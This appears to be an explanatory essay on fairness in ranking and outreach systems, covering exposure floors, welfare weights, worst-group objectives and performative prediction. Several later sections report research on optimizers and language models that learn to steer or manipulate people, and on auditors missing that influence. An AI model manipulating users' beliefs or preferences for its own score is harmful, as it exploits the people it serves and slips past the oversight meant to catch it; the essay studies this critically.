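Floors cost less if the platform can meet them over a month instead of every hour. A news site can show sports stories mainly on weekends, when more sports fans visit. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a simple way to do this, which adds a bonus to the score of any item that has fallen behind:

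bonus = γ × max(0, (t − 1) / T × target − exposure so far).

Here t is the current step, T is the number of steps in the period, and γ sets the strength of the correction. If a group of items should get 300 views in 30 days and has 80 after 10 days, it is 20 views behind schedule. With γ at 0.01, its items get a bonus of 0.2 until they catch up.

The size of the bonus represents how much the platform will sacrifice to give a creator one more view. In the three-creator example, viewers in group 2 switch to Creator 2 only if the bonus is at least 0.5, while Creator 3 needs a bonus of 0.9. By guaranteeing both creators 30 viewers, the platform therefore implies that an extra view of Creator 3 is worth a bigger sacrifice than an extra view of Creator 2, which few platforms would endorse if asked directly.

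### What floors, weights and worst-group objectives cost

Instead of guaranteeing an amount of service, an organization can use a *welfare weight*, which makes a benefit to some people count for more. It can also use a worst-group objective, which means doing as much as possible for whichever group is doing worst. To compare them, suppose the service has 100 contacts to give out, and that A responds 30% of the time and B responds 10% of the time whatever the service does.

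| What the service maximizes | Contacts with A and B | Responses from A and B | Total responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses equally | 100 and 0 | 30 and 0 | 30 |
| All responses, with at least 10 contacts per group | 90 and 10 | 27 and 1 | 28 |
| Responses, with those from B counting double | 100 and 0 | 30 and 0 | 30 |
| Responses, with those from B counting four times | 0 and 100 | 0 and 10 | 10 |
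| Sum of the logarithms of the two groups' responses | 50 and 50 | 15 and 5 | 20 |
| Responses from the worse-off group | 25 and 75 | 7.5 and 7.5 | 15 |

The floor has a predictable cost and guarantees that the service keeps some contact with B, but not that the contact is any good. An optimizer that gains nothing from B will meet the floor as cheaply as it can, perhaps with a form letter, so the rule has to specify the quality of service too.

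A fixed weight makes explicit how much the organization values a response from B, but it can have no effect or too large an one. In this example, B gets nothing if the weight is below 3, and A gets nothing if it is above 3. Using logarithms avoids this jump because each extra response counts for less as a group gets more of them. Only a floor or a better measure of benefit can protect people whose measured benefit is zero, because zero multiplied by any weight is still zero.

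A weight can also fail because the optimizer doesn't look ahead. Giving extra weight to group 3 on the video platform would change nothing at first, because group 3 already sees its favorite creator. The weight matters only if the platform also counts the loss to group 3 after Creator 2 quits. Even then, the opportunity floor would be worthwhile only if the platform counted group 3's satisfaction about one and a half times as much as other people's.

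The worst-group objective protects B most reliably, and it doesn't require anyone to judge how much B's responses are worth. But it spends three-quarters of the budget on B, where contacts have the least effect, and it would give B even more contacts if B responded less.

Training with a worst-group objective may never settle when people react to the policy. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two groups that want opposite answers, 1 and −1. Each group grows when the answer moves toward the one it wants. The first group starts with 40% of users. Repeated worst-case training, similar to the method that Hashimoto and colleagues tested on autocomplete, favors the first group and gives an answer of 0.2. That raises the first group's share to 60%, so the next round favors the second group with an answer of −0.2,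 and the answers keep alternating forever.

Jin and colleagues propose a gentler correction, which adds a penalty to the average loss:

average loss + ρ × Σ pₛ × Lₛ².

Here pₛ is group s's share of users, Lₛ is its average loss, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. A group's influence rises smoothly with its loss instead of jumping whenever that group becomes the worst off. With ρ at 1 in the same example, the answer is about −0.09 after the first round and −0.04 after the second, and continues toward 0, which suits both groups equally. Jin and colleagues prove that the method converges if people's reactions are weak enough. In their experiments with credit data and images of digits, the method also narrowed the gaps between groups, although they simulated people's reactions.

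The right choice depends partly on whether B can recover. If contact would bring B back to 40%, a temporary floor is an investment, and B will soon outrank A without it. If B will always respond at 10%, each guaranteed contact costs 1 unit more than it would have earned in A, every month. That can still be worthwhile for a rent fund or a hospital, but the organization should budget for it as a permanent expense. When the optimizer is a separate company, a government can cover the expense, as risk adjustment payments do for insurers.

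### A reason to change people

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have raised an objection to long horizons. The horizon table shows that B's response rate rises, but not why. Regular contact might restore people's trust, wear down their resistance or make them dependent on the service, and the arithmetic would be the same. Counting long-run results therefore rewards an optimizer for changing people so that they become profitable, and for driving away those who won't.

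Even a plain forecast can create such an incentive. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecast slightly influences a biased coin. The coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and 1 percentage point more often for every 10 points by which the forecast exceeds 50%. Only a forecast of 72.2% matches the resulting frequency of heads, which makes it the stable forecast. But a forecast of 75% has the smallest average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. Exaggerating the forecast reduces the error because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

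Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways to succeed *learning*, which means doing better with people as they are, and *steering*, which means moving people to where success is easier. Suppose the outreach team is at an effort of 8, with demand at 6.4, and considers going back to 10. If demand stayed the same, the team would earn 14 instead of its current 19.2. But the extra effort would raise demand to 8, which would add another 16, for a total of 30. The team would reject the change if it considered only learning, but steering makes the change worthwhile. Here steering revives a neglected neighborhood, but the same formula would also reward the team for creating a demand that people later regretted.

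Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested when learning systems act on this kind of incentive. In one test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowered its score by 0.5 points in the current round but raised it by 1 point in the next. The researchers set the program to count only the current round, so it should never have cooperated, and under ordinary training it almost never did.

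They then added an outer training loop, which ran many copies of the program and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The programs often learned to cooperate. Those that had cooperated earlier were earning higher rewards by the time they were compared, so the outer loop copied them, although no single program took future rewards into account. Q-learning, a standard method, sometimes cooperated without any outer loop, doing so 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

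The researchers also simulated a news recommender scored on how well it predicted clicks. Seeing an article made users more interested in similar ones, and users came back less often if the top article didn't interest them. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of one type of user. Adding the outer loop made predictions improve faster, but the audience and its interests also changed faster. Among recommenders with over 60% accuracy, those with the outer loop caused more change at the same accuracy. The simulation assumes these effects on users, so it can't show how strong they are on a real platform.

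Later work extends the concern beyond click prediction. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) finds that common ways of training recommenders and other AI systems resemble objectives that reward influencing what people want, or locking in what they want now. Fybish and Susnjak note that firms with enough power over a population can steer it toward outcomes more profitable for the firms. The worry is therefore greatest for a dominant platform, whose users have few alternatives.

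Steering can also be a system's purpose. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm, which is meant to prevent the collisions it predicts. An employment office that trains people also changes them, usually at their request. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, propose that policymakers steer a population to reduce inequality between groups. They find that this can reconcile definitions of fairness that conflict when people's behavior is fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) reaches equal error rates by giving groups different incentives, without assuming that the differences between the groups fade over time. It acknowledges that this treats people differently and involves moral trade-offs.

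### Counting only some of the effects

A service can keep the benefits of a long horizon by limiting which changes in people count as success. For example, it could get credit for restoring B's response rate to 40%, where it was before the neglect, but not for raising it further. It would then gain from winning B back but not from pressuring B to reach 60%. If no changes counted, learning would again be the outreach team's only reason to make an effort, and the team would cut its effort to zero.

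That cap limits how much people change, but not how the service gets them to change. Pressure might also be the fastest way to get from 20% to 40%. The service would need a second measure that pressure doesn't improve, such as whether people are still in a job a year later or whether they say afterward that they were glad of the contact. Choosing this measure raises the same difficulties as choosing a label for a health score, and people's later approval is weak evidence if the service has influenced their approval too.

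Monitoring the methods directly is also hard. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied advice that might serve a hidden incentive, measuring how people's beliefs shifted in 1,035 conversations with AI language models. Models can learn to detect manipulative tactics, but the presence of those tactics did not correlate with how far beliefs moved. Leading models' predictions of the size of the shift had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual size. An auditor who counted manipulative messages could therefore miss much of the influence.

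Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive in another way, by constantly moving each program to a different copy of its environment. If a program made a sacrifice, the next program in that copy got the reward. This *context swapping* brought cooperation in the simple tests close to normal levels, with some exceptions, but it did not work well in the news simulation. Even if it had, it would be a poor fit for a neglected group. Giving caseworkers at an employment office new clients every month would remove their reason to manipulate people, but it would also remove their reason to invest in anyone who needs five months of help.

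### A short horizon with floors from outside

The alternative is to let the optimizer count only the current month and have somebody else look ahead. A manager or regulator does the calculation in the horizon table, decides that B is worth restoring, and either sets a floor or tells the service to count each response from B as 1.6 responses. With that weight, contacting B appears to earn 0.2 × 5 × 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 units in the first month, more than the 0.5 from A, so even a one-month optimizer starts contacting B. Whoever set the weight can remove it after three months, because B's rate is about to reach 35% and B will outrank A without it.

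The ranking system is never rewarded for what people become later, so it has less incentive to shape them. The person who set the weight can also explain the decision and answer for it. But the manager has to know roughly how fast B would recover, and may have to run a trial that loses money to find out. Floors can also stay in place after they are no longer needed. An organization that profits from exclusion has little reason to set them, so some will have to be required by law.

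A short horizon can be undone by selecting among systems based on their long-term results. A company might build a recommender that counts only today's clicks, try 20 versions of it, and keep the one with the highest profit after a year. That selection works like the outer loop in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, and it could favor a version that happens to make users more profitable. Floors can have the same problem. De Pasquale and colleagues suggest that a fast system meet exposure targets chosen by a slower process. If the slower process picks the targets that maximize engagement over several years, the incentive to change people remains, but in the choice of targets. Whoever chooses the versions or the targets would also have to check what happened to the users, including those who left.

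Removing the incentive to cause a harm doesn't stop a system from causing it by accident. A recommender that optimizes only for today's clicks can still narrow someone's interests as a side effect.

How far ahead a system should look therefore depends on what it measures. An employment office that counts people still in work a year later can safely use a long horizon, because it is hard to score well without helping somebody. A video platform that counts minutes watched can raise that number in many ways that harm its users, so it should keep the horizon short and let people who don't profit from the minutes set its floors.
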